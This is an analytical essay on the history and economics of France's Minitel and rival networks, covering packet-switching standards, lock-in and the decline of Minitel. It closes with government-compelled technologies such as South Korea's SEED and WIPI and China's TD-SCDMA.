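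Figures from France also suggest that free terminals are only part of the answer. According to Hart, there were 1.3 million Minitel terminals at the end of 1985, and 158,000 of them were rented at 85 francs a month, or less than £8. Prestel had about 65,000 terminals then, in a country with about as many people. So more than twice as many customers were paying for a Minitel terminal as were using Prestel at all. The comparison isn't quite fair to Prestel, because its sets cost much more to rent and Minitel's renters benefited from services that had joined to reach the million people with free terminals. Still, those 158,000 customers must have thought the services were worth the rent.

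Prestel opened a gateway to outside computers in March 1982 and had 17 such connections by June 1984, but growth remained modest. This was a weak test of whether better hosting could have rescued Prestel without free terminals, because the gateway was expensive. BT estimated in 1985 that a provider serving up to ten callers at once would pay at least £16,000 to set up the software, then at least £4,280 a year for communications and £8,600 for use of Prestel. The first year would cost nearly £29,000, about three times the 100,000 francs that could start a service in France.

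101 Online, the San Francisco version of Minitel, used French technology but failed. *The Era of Fragmentation* blames the lack of free terminals for the failure and for the weak results of similar exports to Belgium and Ireland. IEEE Spectrum points out that 101 Online also kept all its data in one office, and argues that this sort of centralization shut out small firms. Because 101 Online differed from the French original in both ways, it cannot serve as a natural experiment to determine which difference was decisive.

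The same problem affects the whole comparison. France, the only success, had free terminals, independent servers, simple billing, a useful public directory and a telephone monopoly that was willing to lose money for years. Anything that France had and the others lacked will seem to explain the result. No country gave away terminals but kept all services on a central computer, and none combined a French-style Kiosk with expensive terminals, so the causes cannot be separated. The best guess is that cheap terminals were necessary for a mass audience and that independent servers gave the audience a reason to stay, but five cases cannot prove it.

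### Circuits and datagrams

Minitel's closed network and fixed standard did little harm in the 1980s, when French households had no other network they wanted to reach. Both became a serious handicap later because of a dispute that engineers had begun before Minitel existed, over how a network should carry packets of data.

Telephone administrations favored virtual circuits, and in 1976 they agreed on X.25 as the international standard for them. Under X.25, which Transpac used, a computer first requests a connection to a particular address. The switches choose a route and each records the call in memory, so packets then need to carry only a short channel number. The packets follow the same path and arrive in order, and the network corrects transmission errors along the way. The connection works like a telephone call between the two computers, although other calls share the same lines.

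The alternative was the datagram, a packet that the network routes independently of other packets, without first setting up a call. Each packet carries its full destination address, and each switch forwards it without keeping a record of the packets that came before. Two packets from the same message may take different routes, arrive in the wrong order or disappear. The computers at either end number the packets, sort them and ask again for any that are missing.

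Virtual circuits suited a service like Minitel. An X.25 data packet normally needs a 3-byte header (the part with the addressing information), while TCP/IP, the pair of datagram protocols behind today's internet, needs at least 40 bytes. At Minitel's speed of about 120 characters a second, sending 40 bytes takes a third of a second, which is a long time for one keystroke. With datagrams, the terminal would also have needed the processing power to sort packets, which the DGT had left out to keep the terminal cheap. Virtual circuits also let the operator charge by the minute and promise a certain quality, because the network tracks when each call starts and ends.

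Datagrams were better suited to joining networks. A datagram network tries to deliver each packet but doesn't guarantee delivery, so it requires very little of the networks it connects to. A machine on the border between two networks only has to read the address and pass the packet on, and the networks can be completely different inside. Both networks handle the packet the same way whether it contains text, a picture or part of a telephone conversation. This made network openness easy to achieve and let people invent new services without asking the operators to change anything.

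### How France dropped Cyclades

France had a datagram network of its own. The engineer Louis Pouzin began Cyclades in 1972 at the state's computer science institute, IRIA (later Inria), and first demonstrated it in 1973. Cyclades relied on the computers at each end to order packets and recover lost ones. American researchers who were then looking for a way to connect different networks borrowed from it. The historian Paloque Berges describes Pouzin as exporting his datagrams across the Atlantic to the team behind the Arpanet. One member of the Cyclades group, Gérard Le Lann, spent a year at Stanford with Vint Cerf, who was designing TCP with Robert Kahn.

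At home, Cyclades competed with the state telephone administration, the PTT, which had a monopoly on data transmission, so a research network could operate only with its permission. The PTT was building its own network, Transpac, and did not want public money to go to a rival. The government body that had sponsored Cyclades disappeared in a reorganization after the 1974 election, funding ran out over the following years, and by 1981 the network had closed.

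Cyclades was a research network linking a few dozen computers at most. Nobody had a plan or a budget for bringing it to households, and Transpac was soon carrying business data across the country. When France abandoned Cyclades, it lost a group of people with early experience of the design the internet later used and a network on which they could have continued to work, but not the internet itself. Some of that work resumed without a national plan in 1983, when French researchers and engineers began building Fnet, an informal network of Unix computers that formed the French branch of EUnet, a European network run from the Netherlands.

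### The standards that governments preferred

By the late 1970s many governments and companies wanted one set of networking rules that no manufacturer controlled. IBM, the largest computer maker, had its own networking system, and customers who adopted it tended to keep buying from IBM. In 1977 the International Organization for Standardization began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Hubert Zimmermann, who had worked on Cyclades, became one of its main architects. The basic OSI model, published in 1984, divides communication into seven layers, from the electrical signal on the wire to the program the user sees. This lets engineers replace one layer without redesigning the others.

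OSI had strong government support, and a sensible official in the mid-1980s would probably have expected it to succeed. In December 1986 the European Community told public bodies to ask for standards like OSI in their larger computer contracts. In the United States, federal agencies had to require OSI in new networking purchases from August 1990. Even the Defense Department, which had paid for TCP/IP, planned to move to OSI eventually.

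OSI lost in large part because of its committees. Telephone administrations wanted virtual circuits and many computer engineers wanted datagrams, so the standard allowed both, and two products could comply with OSI yet be unable to communicate with each other. Finished products came late and were often expensive. The standards organizations also charged for copies of the documents.

TCP/IP already worked, and anyone could obtain its specifications free. The Defense Department paid the University of California, Berkeley, to include it in a version of Unix that spread through universities in the 1980s. The American purchasing rule required agencies to buy equipment that supported OSI, but they could still run TCP/IP on it to reach people who were already using TCP/IP. The government dropped the requirement in 1995.

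The contest also shows that formal rules are a poor measure of how open a standard is. OSI gave national standards bodies around the world a vote, while a small circle of mostly American researchers, many of them with defense funding, made the early decisions about TCP/IP. But a programmer with an idea could test it on the internet the same week, whereas an OSI delegate had to wait much longer. If other people liked the programmer's idea, they copied it, and a formal standard could follow.

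### Public money behind the winner

The internet was as much a government creation as Minitel. The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for the ARPANET, which connected its first computers in 1969. ARPA also paid for the development of the TCP/IP protocols and required ARPANET sites to switch to them on January 1, 1983, or lose their connection. The National Science Foundation (NSF) made TCP/IP compulsory on its own network, NSFNET, which opened in 1986 to link universities with supercomputer centers. These requirements gave TCP/IP many users before it had much of a commercial market.

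NSF spent about $200 million on its network program between 1986 and 1995. France had spent 8.3 billion francs (roughly $1 billion) on Minitel by the end of 1987. The NSF figure understates what the American network cost, because universities, state governments and companies paid for much of the rest of it, and users needed computers that cost far more than a Minitel terminal. NSF paid for a network among institutions that already owned computers and never had to equip households.

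NSFNET's national backbone connected regional networks, which connected university networks. Separate organizations ran these networks, and a new one could join by using TCP/IP and finding an existing network willing to exchange traffic with it. The internet didn't need a central gateway to identify and bill callers, so it had no equivalent of the Kiosk, and providers had to find their own ways to make money, often through advertising.

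This structure made the handover to private operators fairly simple. NSF encouraged the regional networks to look for commercial customers, whose fees helped spread the costs. It banned ordinary business traffic from its backbone, which gave companies a reason to build their own, and by 1991 several of these companies had agreed to exchange traffic directly. A 1992 law gave NSF more freedom to support networks that also carried commercial traffic. On April 30, 1995, NSF retired its backbone. The regional networks then bought their long-distance connections from private companies, at first with help from NSF, and most users would not have noticed the change.

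A similar handover would have been very hard with Minitel because its terminals and servers all depended on the gateways for connections and billing. France eventually turned the DGT into a company, but whoever owned the gateways still controlled the system. Several firms could compete to carry internet traffic because none of them had to own a central gateway.

Standard openness proved useful in the same years. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, which is also publicly funded. He didn't need permission from the internet's operators, because web pages travelled in packets like any other data. In April 1993 CERN put the web's basic software in the public domain. Putting similar pages on Minitel would have required France Télécom to approve a new format and users to replace their terminals.

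### Do states build closed systems?

States have built both open and closed systems. Cyclades, the ARPANET and NSFNET were all state projects with open designs, and outsiders helped write the standard for Telidon, another state project. Prestel and Minitel's gateways fit the popular reading that states build closed systems and markets build open ones, but even Minitel's publishers-only rule came from private newspapers lobbying for protection.

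Private companies built many of the closed systems. The Source, an early American online service, kept all its content in a single computer center in McLean, Virginia. CompuServe, a larger competitor, also kept its services on its own machines. IEEE Spectrum compares the Kiosk with Apple's app store, where a private company also approves the services, collects the money and keeps a share. The internet's growth in American homes also depended on regulation, since federal rules had forced AT&T to let customers attach other companies' equipment, including modems, to its telephone lines.

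Leaving videotex to the market did not produce an American Minitel either. The Mercurians essay attributes the weak American interest in videotex to fragmented telecommunications policy and a preference for market-based strategies. *From Information to Communication*, a study of the French experience, suggests that antitrust rulings were partly to blame because they kept the big telephone and computer companies from combining their technologies. It also suggests that the regulator added to the problem by not setting a standard for terminals. On this account, the United States had too little coordination to build a mass videotex service. That may have been lucky, because no large videotex network stood in the way when the web arrived.

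An operator's source of revenue predicts its openness better than state ownership does. The PTT, BT and CompuServe all charged for access to their systems, so each had a reason to keep control of the connection. ARPA, NSF and the Cyclades team wanted researchers to share computers and had no household customers to bill, so they lost nothing when someone connected another network. This pattern rests on few cases and applies more to networks and standards than to services. The French administration earned more when outside firms offered popular services, and it welcomed those firms, including the ones with fake newspapers.

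## Lock-in and the decline of Minitel

The income that made the French administration welcome outside firms also gave it a reason to keep Minitel running after a better network had arrived. Minitel's busiest year was 1993, when CERN released the web's software, but it stayed open until 2012. People stay with old systems for several reasons, and many of Minitel's users and providers were not locked in, although lock-in is the usual explanation for its survival.

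### When staying counts as lock-in

Let G be what a user would gain over the coming years by using the new system instead of the old one. Let C be the switching cost, the one-time loss of money, effort or contacts from moving. A user is locked in when the new system is better but G is less than C.

| Why the user stays | Condition |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | G is zero or negative, so the user would stay even if moving cost nothing |
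| Lock-in | G is positive but smaller than C |
| Habit | G is larger than C, but the user has not made the comparison or does not act on it |
| Monopoly | There is no other system to move to |

With a communication system, G also depends on how many other people have moved. Suppose a chat user's gain is 40n − 10, where n is the share of friends already on the new system, and the switching cost is 10. With 30 percent of the friends gone, the gain is only 2, so the user stays. If everyone moved, each would gain 30, or 20 after the switching cost, yet nobody wants to move until half the others have. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describes this as a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody benefits from changing course alone.

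Once more than half of users have switched, the same network effects that kept people on the old system lead the rest to leave. The OECD warned in 1998 that Minitel faced such a "reverse network effect", in which fewer users would make it less profitable for providers, and fewer services would drive away more users.

### The dispute over path dependence

Economists disagree about how often whole markets get stuck in this way. The best-known argument that they do is *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985), a short history of the typewriter keyboard. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival layouts were arguably better. Then typing schools began to teach touch typing on QWERTY. A typist's training had to match the machine, so each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers. Retraining typists was expensive and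 changing the keys was cheap, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. David calls this kind of process path-dependent, because early and partly accidental events have a lasting influence on the outcome.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modeled lock-in mathematically. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives a numerical version. Half of the adopters value technology A at 10 and B at 8, the other half the reverse, and every adoption adds 0.1 to the value of the technology chosen. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who initially preferred B choose A, and B never recovers. Which technology gets that far ahead depends on the order in which people happen to arrive.

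The result can also be inefficient. Suppose everyone agrees that A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while B is worth 4 and gains 0.3. The first person picks A, and so does everyone after them. A hundred adopters of A get a total value of 1,495, but a hundred adopters of B would have got 1,885.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, object that people can foresee such losses and make money by preventing them. An owner of B could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. On the numbers above, the owner would have to pay the first 20 adopters a total of 63 before B caught up with A, for an eventual gain of 390. If the owner waits until 80 people have adopted A, the subsidy rises to about 334, spread over 47 adopters.

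Liebowitz and Margolis therefore count lock-in as a market failure only if somebody could have recognized the mistake and corrected it at a reasonable cost. They doubt that such cases are common. Their argument about the keyboard is stronger than David's. He relied on US Navy tests in which retraining on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself in ten days, but the tests were dubious, and other studies put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. Puffert replies that foresight is usually poor when a technology is new, which is when the choice gets made. Arthur (1989) argues in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that rational guesses about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

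Minitel is a difficult case for this debate because a state monopoly built it. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their claim to private markets and concede that less is known about other settings. Still, their remedy, in which a technology's owner subsidizes early adopters, matches how Minitel started, with free terminals. In the early 1990s, the internet had no sponsor in France willing to subsidize household adoption in the same way.

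### Households and the price of a computer

A French household could try the internet without giving anything up, because the terminal was on free loan and could stay by the telephone. The expensive part was the computer. The OECD's prices for 1997 start at 5,000 francs for a computer, 1,000 for a modem, and 55 francs a month plus 15 francs an hour for internet access. An hour on Minitel's basic Kiosk tariff cost about 60 francs. Leaving the computer aside, the two cost the same at

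660 + 15h = 60h, or h ≈ 15 hours a year.

The average Minitel terminal was used for 13.5 hours in 1997, not counting the directory, and much of that time was on cheaper numbers than the Kiosk's. Even with a free computer, an average household would have saved nothing on the services it already used by switching. Its reason to switch would have been something Minitel did poorly or not at all, such as email or pictures.

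Heavy users, by contrast, could save money by switching. Ten hours a month cost 7,200 francs a year on Minitel and 2,460 on the internet, so the savings would cover a computer and modem in about fifteen months. But heavy users often went online to chat, and those who did come closest to being locked in, because an internet chat room was worth little to them until the other regulars had moved there too.

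Some users avoided the choice by connecting to Minitel from a computer. The number of emulation boards, which let a PC act as a Minitel terminal, grew from 390,000 in 1993 to 1.3 million in 1996. Their owners faced a small switching cost because they already had the hardware and could use both networks for as long as they liked.

### A provider's choice

Service providers had more to lose. A hypothetical provider that sold 10,000 hours a year on the Kiosk and kept 40 francs an hour would earn 400,000 francs. A free website would cost it 50,000 francs a year to run and bring in 5 francs of advertising per hour of use.

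- If the provider opens the site and a fifth of its Minitel use moves there, it loses 2,000 × 40 = 80,000 francs of Kiosk income. To cover that and the running costs, the site needs 130,000 ÷ 5 = 26,000 hours of use.
- If it leaves Minitel altogether, it needs 450,000 ÷ 5 = 90,000 hours, nine times its present traffic, minus whatever it saves by switching off the old server.

France had about 500,000 web users in 1996 and some 16 million Minitel users, so almost no one could have reached nine times the traffic on the web. By the test above, this provider was satisfied rather than locked in, because the web was a worse business for it. But while firms like this stayed off the web, French users found less there and had less reason to use it.

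Banks and mail-order companies had less reason to keep customers on Minitel, because they earned their money from accounts and goods and lost no Kiosk income when a customer moved to the web. Use of 3614, the cheap number for such services, fell from 33.9 million hours in 1994 to an estimated 30.6 million in 1997, while use of the main Kiosk number, 3615, rose from 33.3 million to an estimated 39.2 million. If callers had been leaving only because of high prices, use of the more expensive number should have fallen first. The figures fit better with the view that providers determined how quickly use moved to the web, though three years of partly estimated data can't settle the question.

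Payment by the minute also discouraged providers from improving Minitel. A service that shortened a ten-minute purchase to four minutes reduced its income from 6.67 francs to 2.67. In a France Télécom survey, more than 80 percent of respondents wanted Minitel to be faster, but the firms that could have made it faster would have lost income by doing so.

In a 1997 France Télécom survey of Minitel service providers, 75 percent had a website or planned one, though 62 percent expected to make no money on the internet. Louis Roncin, who headed their trade association, said most French service companies wanted to keep the Minitel network and above all its payment system, which would give them time to grow before they faced competition on the internet. He was asking for protection as much as complaining about switching costs. France Télécom tried to carry the Kiosk over to the internet in April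 1996, and an official report published by Vie publique also proposed this, but web users could often find a free site instead. Public services had helped to create the problem. A report by the Sénat recorded the complaint that the national railway charged Minitel users for timetables they could consult for free at the station.

### From the peak to the shutdown

France Télécom could easily overlook the start of the decline. These are the OECD's figures, without the directory:

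| Year | Calls (millions) | Hours (millions) | France Télécom's Kiosk revenue (millions of francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1,094 | 89.7 | 2,994 |
| 1994 | 1,130 | 87.0 | 3,060 |
| 1995 | 1,091 | 84.0 | 3,100 (estimate) |
| 1996 | 1,118 | 85.0 | 3,200 |
| 1997 | 1,157 | 83.0 | 2,900 |

Hours of Minitel use fell by only 7 percent between 1993 and 1997. People made more calls, but the calls were shorter. Revenue kept rising for three years after use peaked because Kiosk revenue per hour rose from 33 francs to 38, so income did not reflect the decline until 1997.

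In 1994, French officials correctly saw serious defects in the internet. Prime Minister Édouard Balladur had asked Gérard Théry, the engineer who had launched Minitel, to advise him on "information highways". In *Les autoroutes de l'information*, Théry (1994) wrote that the internet had no security, no guarantee of delivery, no directory, and no means of billing except subscriptions. Its worldwide revenue from services was a twelfth of Minitel's. Théry concluded that the internet's cooperative way of working was not designed for commercial services and that it could not become the world's information highway by itself. He wanted optical fiber to every home instead, carrying video calls and multimedia.

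In the report, which later accounts often treat as a blunder, Théry also wrote that the internet was tending to prevail worldwide and that its 20 million users proved that demand for a universal network was growing fast. His mistake was to treat the internet's defects as permanent. Anyone could write a search engine or a secure payment program for it, and people soon wrote both.

Confidence in Minitel lasted longer inside France Télécom. In *GOSIP & compliance*, a message to an internet history mailing list, Crépin-Leblond (2022) recalls presenting an internet project in 1997 to senior executives of France Télécom, Transpac and the content company VTCOM. He writes that they laughed and asked how anyone could make money from free services. This is one man's memory, 25 years later, of a meeting at which he was turned away. But providers were asking the same question, and it was a fair one at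 the time. Some of the company did support the internet, and in 1996 it had opened its own access service, Wanadoo, while Minitel continued as a separate business.

The government changed course on August 25, 1997, when the new prime minister, Lionel Jospin, spoke at Hourtin, near Bordeaux. According to Kessler's (1997) English translation, *new Prime Min-> Internet a priority of France*, Jospin praised Minitel as a precursor but said it was technologically limited and risked holding back newer applications. He noted that Minitel had taken ten years to reach 25,000 services, while nearly 100,000 websites now appeared every month. He asked France Télécom to propose incentives for moving Minitel's services to the internet, with the government's own services going first. *Goodbye Minitel, welcome to the internet* (Bellon, 2020) treats the speech as a turning point in a country where officials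 had been reluctant to adopt internet solutions.

France Télécom planned a new terminal that would reach both networks without a computer. It was to go on sale in 1999 for 2,000 to 3,000 francs, but the first models would not play sound or show moving pictures. The OECD expected that such a product would always be catching up with its competitors.

Minitel then shrank for more than a decade. The blog post *Minitel Reached 25 Million People* gives 10 million connections a month in February 2009, compared with about 96 million calls a month in 1997. That is a drop of close to 90 percent, though the two counts may not cover the same services. According to the same post, 810,000 terminals were still in service when France Télécom shut down the gateways on June 30, 2012.

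### Did Minitel delay the internet in France?

France did fall behind. In 1990, 11 percent of French homes had a personal computer, compared with 15 percent in the United States. By 1995 the figures were 14.3 and 25.5 percent, and Germany had reached 25 percent. Two years later only 15 percent of French homes had one. In August 1996, 9 percent of French firms with ten or more employees were connected to the internet. The half million French web users of that year were less than 1 percent of the population. (The OECD also reports that 7.5 percent of French homes went online regularly in 1996, which would be well over a million homes and cannot be squared with half a million users.)

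*Technological national learning in France* attributes the delay to the country's early lead in electronic commerce and rejects the common view that France Télécom's monopoly was responsible. The two causes are hard to separate because the monopoly had built and subsidized that lead. Brousseau (2001), in *Globalization and E-Commerce*, also attributes part of the delay to older technologies, including Minitel and the private data links that companies used for orders and invoices.

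Computer ownership alone is weak evidence that Minitel held France back. Italy and Spain had no mass videotex service, yet their ownership rates in 1995, 14 and 12 percent, were no higher than France's. About four-fifths of French homes had no Minitel terminal, so free terminals can't explain why most homes didn't buy a computer. But the fifth that had one matters more than its size suggests, because Minitel's users had above-average incomes and education, and in other countries people like them were the first to go online.

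Modems are a better test because they show what people did once they had a computer. The first two columns are OECD figures for 1995, and the last column is the second divided by the first.

| Country | Homes with a computer | Homes with a computer and modem | Share of computer homes with a modem |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.5% | 15.4% | 60% |
| Canada | 28.8% | 9.8% | 34% |
| United Kingdom | 20.8% | 4.0% | 19% |
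| Japan | 15.6% | 3.0% | 19% |
| France | 14.3% | 1.0% | 7% |

French computer owners were much less likely to have a modem than British or Japanese ones. A shortage of computers can't explain this difference, but Minitel can, because a family with a working terminal had less reason to spend 1,000 francs on another way to check its bank account. The comparison covers only five countries and a single year, and the French figure, at just 1 percent, could be quite inaccurate.

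Prices and language also played a part. Most Americans paid nothing extra for a long local call, while the French paid by the minute to be online. This helps to explain why France trailed the United States, but not why it trailed Britain and Germany, where callers also paid by the minute. About 70 percent of web servers were in English in 1997, and *French Minitel, Internet and the Superhighway* (Dauncey, 1997) describes the internet's American and English-speaking origins as a challenge to French society. Yet fewer people spoke Danish or Dutch than French, and Denmark and the Netherlands had about twice France's rate of computer ownership. Jospin blamed a weak computer industry, too little content in French, and too little support for small and innovative firms. Minitel contributed to the lack of French content because French publishers could earn more there than on the internet.

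Minitel probably delayed home use of the internet in France by a year or two among people who would otherwise have gone online early, and had much less effect on everyone else. The delay also did less harm than figures for internet use suggest. In 1994, 1.2 million French households bought something through Minitel, while 800,000 American households bought something over the internet. French firms and users turned to the internet in large numbers around 1998, and France gained on the leading countries in 1999 and 2000 before the collapse in internet share prices slowed its progress. By 2010, roughly three-quarters of the French population was online, not far behind Germany and Britain.

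### How Bildschirmtext became T-Online

West Germany's videotex service had been a disappointment in the 1980s, but it had a better ending than Minitel. The operator gave its customers a migration path, a planned way to move from the old system to its successor:

1. By 1986, customers could buy adapters that connected home computers to Bildschirmtext, so they no longer needed a television with a decoder.
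2. In the early 1990s, the operator renamed the service Datex-J and concentrated on home users.
3. In 1995, Deutsche Telekom, which had taken over the Bundespost's telecommunications business, introduced the T-Online brand. It combined internet access with the old service in one software package.
4. At the end of 2001, it switched off the last access to Bildschirmtext.

In 1995, a customer who banked through Bildschirmtext could keep doing so and try the web from the same program. That made C very small, and it didn't matter how many other people had moved, because T-Online's users could reach both groups. Deutsche Telekom also announced an improved videotex standard that year, but it never caught on. People were willing to use T-Online to move to the internet but had little interest in better videotex, which was a bad sign for the terminal France Télécom was planning.

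Deutsche Telekom had an easier job. Its customers had paid for their own equipment, and many already used computers, whereas France had six million terminals that could not display a web page. Bildschirmtext had also never brought in income like the Kiosk's, so the company risked little by helping its customers leave. France Télécom could have made a similar offer to the owners of its 1.3 million emulation boards, who already had computers. That would have put part of some 3 billion francs a year at risk, and most of the benefit would have gone to its customers.

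## National technologies that people were required to use

Most French households could drop Minitel, so its long decline is reasonable evidence of what they thought of it. Some governments have taken that choice away. South Korea required its banks to use a Korean cipher and its mobile carriers to sell phones with Korean software. China told its largest carrier to build a Chinese type of mobile network, and Russia is now pushing its citizens onto a Russian messaging app. All four technologies reached tens of millions of people, but those numbers are poor evidence of their quality.

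### What compelled use can show

A government compels people to use a technology when it penalizes them for avoiding it or removes the alternatives. It can do this by law, by blocking rivals, or by requiring a company, as a condition of its licence, to supply the technology to customers whether or not they asked for it.

Let V be what the national product is worth to a user, R what the best rival is worth, and P the cost that the government adds to choosing the rival, such as a fine, a lost public service or the trouble of getting around a block. The user picks the national product when

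V > R − P.

Suppose P is the penalty for using a foreign product instead of the national one. If P is zero, use of the national product shows that people think it is better. But if a national messenger is worth 3 to each user, a foreign one is worth 10, and P is 8, the foreign one is worth only 2 after the penalty. Everybody then uses the national one, as they would if it were worth 12, so the number of users doesn't show whether the product is good. Better evidence comes from how people behave when the rule only partly applies to them, and from what everyone does once the rule ends.

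An order can get people to adopt a good technology when everyone is waiting for others to move first, so compulsion isn't always a sign of a bad product. ARPA's 1983 order ended such a wait for TCP/IP, which millions of people with no connection to the Defense Department later adopted freely. Their choice, unlike ARPA's order, is evidence that TCP/IP was good.

| Technology | Who had to comply | What users could still choose |
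|---|---|---|
| SEED (South Korea) | Banks, and through them their customers | Any browser, except for banking and shopping |
| WIPI (South Korea) | Mobile carriers | Phones that ran WIPI |
| TD-SCDMA (China) | China Mobile | Two rival carriers with foreign standards |
| Max (Russia) | Phone sellers, schools, public employees | Blocked rivals, with some effort |
| Jike (China), Sputnik (Russia) | Nobody | Established search engines |

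### How a Korean cipher led to an American browser

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, limiting web browsers distributed abroad to 40-bit keys and later to 56-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for the computers of the time to try them all. South Korea wanted safe online commerce but could not get strong enough encryption from American firms, so a government agency developed SEED, a cipher with 128-bit keys, in 1998.

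The trouble came from the way banks had to deliver it, which Kim, Huh and Anderson (2011) describe in *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea*:

1. In 1999 the government launched a system in which each bank customer held a digital certificate, a file that proves the holder's identity. Twenty banks were using it by the end of 2000.
2. No standard browser supported SEED, so the banks had to give customers an extra program, a plugin, to do the encryption.
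3. Most Koreans already used Microsoft's Internet Explorer. The banks and their security suppliers therefore wrote the plugin with ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that worked only in that browser.
4. Anyone who wanted to bank online now needed Internet Explorer and Windows.

Web developers then designed other sites for Internet Explorer too, according to NDTV's *How South Korea became slave to Microsoft Internet Explorer*. *South Korea's Infertile SEED* (2007) quotes a description of how this left people with Apple or Linux computers unable to bank, shop or use government sites online. The policy was meant to free Korea from American limits on encryption, but it had made the country depend on one American company for its browser and operating system.

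Online banking was very popular, although customers had no choice of cipher. By September 2009 Koreans had 57 million online accounts, in a population of 49 million. Kim and colleagues tried to distinguish people's views of the cipher from their views of online banking by surveying 401 volunteers, 80 of whom had also banked online in another country. Of those 80, 70 percent preferred the foreign service, mostly because it was simpler or more compatible with web standards. Of the 24 who preferred the Korean service, 14 said it felt more secure.

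A second survey by the same team is stronger evidence because it covers what people did when they had a choice. About half of the respondents used another browser for everything except banking, at a time when Internet Explorer accounted for over 90 percent of browser use in Korea. This suggests that the rules were responsible for a large part of Microsoft's lead. But the respondents were young, well educated and keen on technology, so the share in the whole population would have been smaller.

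The extra security was modest. In a government survey of 849 people, 98 percent kept the secret key for their certificate on a hard disk or a memory stick, protected only by a password. Two hackers obtained such passwords by recording victims' keystrokes and stole 450 million won (about $386,000) from 86 accounts without needing to break SEED.

Washington relaxed its export limits in 2000, which removed the original reason for SEED, but taking it out of daily life took far longer. Kim Ki-chang, a law professor, spent six years in court trying to open online transactions to other browsers. *Court Defends Microsoft Browser Monoculture* (Kim, 2009) reports that the Supreme Court ended his case in October 2009. Smartphones did more than the lawsuits to bring change. They couldn't run ActiveX, so their owners couldn't use them to bank or shop, and regulators came under pressure to allow other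 methods. In July 2010 Woori Bank opened its service to Firefox, Chrome, Safari and Opera (Kim, 2010, *Online banking wiggles out of Microsoft chokehold*).

Many sites later replaced ActiveX with ordinary programs that customers still had to download. The government ended the special legal status of its certificates only in December 2020. *South Korea's online security dead end* (2023) traces the continuing reliance on local security programs to a distrust of American technology that persisted after the export limits ended. Banks also had a more practical reason to keep using the programs, because if a customer lost money, a bank that had installed everything on the official list could argue that it had done its duty. Kim and colleagues recommended that regulators require banks to refund fraud victims and let the banks choose their own technology.

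### Korean phones before and after WIPI

Smartphones reached Korea late, partly because of another compulsory standard. WIPI, the Wireless Internet Platform for Interoperability, was a layer of software between a phone's hardware and its applications. Korea's three carriers had been using incompatible systems, so developers had to rewrite each game for each carrier. One carrier also paid royalties for BREW, a platform from the American company Qualcomm. With WIPI, developers could write a program once for every Korean phone. From April 2005, carriers had to include WIPI on new phones with internet access. After the United States objected on Qualcomm's behalf, Korea allowed BREW on phones that also had WIPI.

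Foreign manufacturers now had to adapt their software for a single country that bought a little over 20 million phones a year. Motorola did, but Nokia, then the world's largest phone maker, stayed away, and the iPhone, introduced in 2007, did not go on general sale in Korea. CDMA, the radio standard that Korean networks had long used, was also an obstacle, because most Nokia phones did not support it. Nokia had given up on the country before WIPI became compulsory.

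The regulator dropped the requirement on April 1, 2009, and Nokia returned that year. The carrier KT began selling the iPhone in November, after the regulator also settled a dispute over licences for location services, and sold about half a million in four months. Korea had fewer than a million smartphone subscribers at the end of 2009 and more than 20 million two years later. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, since smartphones were spreading everywhere, but its speed suggests that many Koreans had been waiting for phones they could not buy.

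Korean manufacturers came through the change very well. Samsung answered the iPhone with its Galaxy phones and soon became the world's largest smartphone maker. But those phones ran Google's Android, and WIPI disappeared. The rule had kept WIPI on nearly every new phone in Korea for four years, but nobody outside the country wanted the platform, and Koreans did not miss it.

### TD-SCDMA and the price of learning

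China's compulsory standard, TD-SCDMA, has better defenders. It was a third-generation (3G) mobile technology that the state-owned company Datang developed with Siemens of Germany. Most 3G networks sent and received on separate frequency bands, but TD-SCDMA used one band for both, alternating between them many times a second. This saved spectrum and let a carrier give more of the time to downloads, which is useful because people download far more than they send.

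In January 2009 the Chinese government licensed three 3G networks. China Unicom got WCDMA, the standard most common abroad, and China Telecom got CDMA2000, which was mainly American. China Mobile, by far the largest and richest of the three, had to use TD-SCDMA. This requirement applied only to the carrier, and its customers could in principle switch to a competitor.

The service was poor at first. Coverage had gaps, and there were few phones because the world's chip makers had little reason to support a standard with one buyer. China Unicom had the iPhone from 2009, while China Mobile waited until January 2014. The carriers' results for the end of 2013 show how customers responded:

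| Carrier | 3G standard | Mobile customers (millions) | 3G customers (millions) | Share on 3G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | TD-SCDMA | 767 | 192 | 25% |
| China Unicom | WCDMA | 281 | 123 | 44% |
| China Telecom | CDMA2000 | 186 | 103 | 56% |

China Mobile had the most 3G customers of the three carriers, but that number alone overstates its success because only a quarter of its own customers had taken the service. The comparison with the other carriers is imperfect because China Mobile had more rural and low-spending customers. Many unhappy customers also stayed on its older network because changing carrier meant giving up their phone numbers.

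Estimates in the Chinese press put China Mobile's total spending on TD-SCDMA, including phone subsidies, at around 200 billion yuan (more than $30 billion), or about 1,000 yuan for each of its 3G customers in 2013. The network was also short-lived. China Mobile launched a fourth-generation (4G) service at the end of that year and had 90 million people on it twelve months later.

Defenders of TD-SCDMA reply that Chinese engineers learned from building it how to design a whole mobile system, negotiate in international standards bodies, and make the chips and test equipment. The engineers then helped write TD-LTE, the 4G standard that also alternates between sending and receiving. Carriers in Japan, India and the United States adopted TD-LTE, and most 5G networks now use the same principle on their main frequencies. Defenders therefore consider 200 billion yuan a fair price for a leading place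 in 4G and 5G.

Critics think that Chinese firms would have got there anyway. Both views fit the bare fact that China did badly in 3G and well afterwards, so deciding between them takes more specific evidence:

| Evidence | If TD-SCDMA taught the skills | If firms would have learned them anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors of important Chinese 4G and 5G patents | Many had worked on TD-SCDMA | Most had worked on WCDMA or other systems |
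| Firms that did best in 4G | Those most committed to TD-SCDMA | Those already winning contracts abroad |
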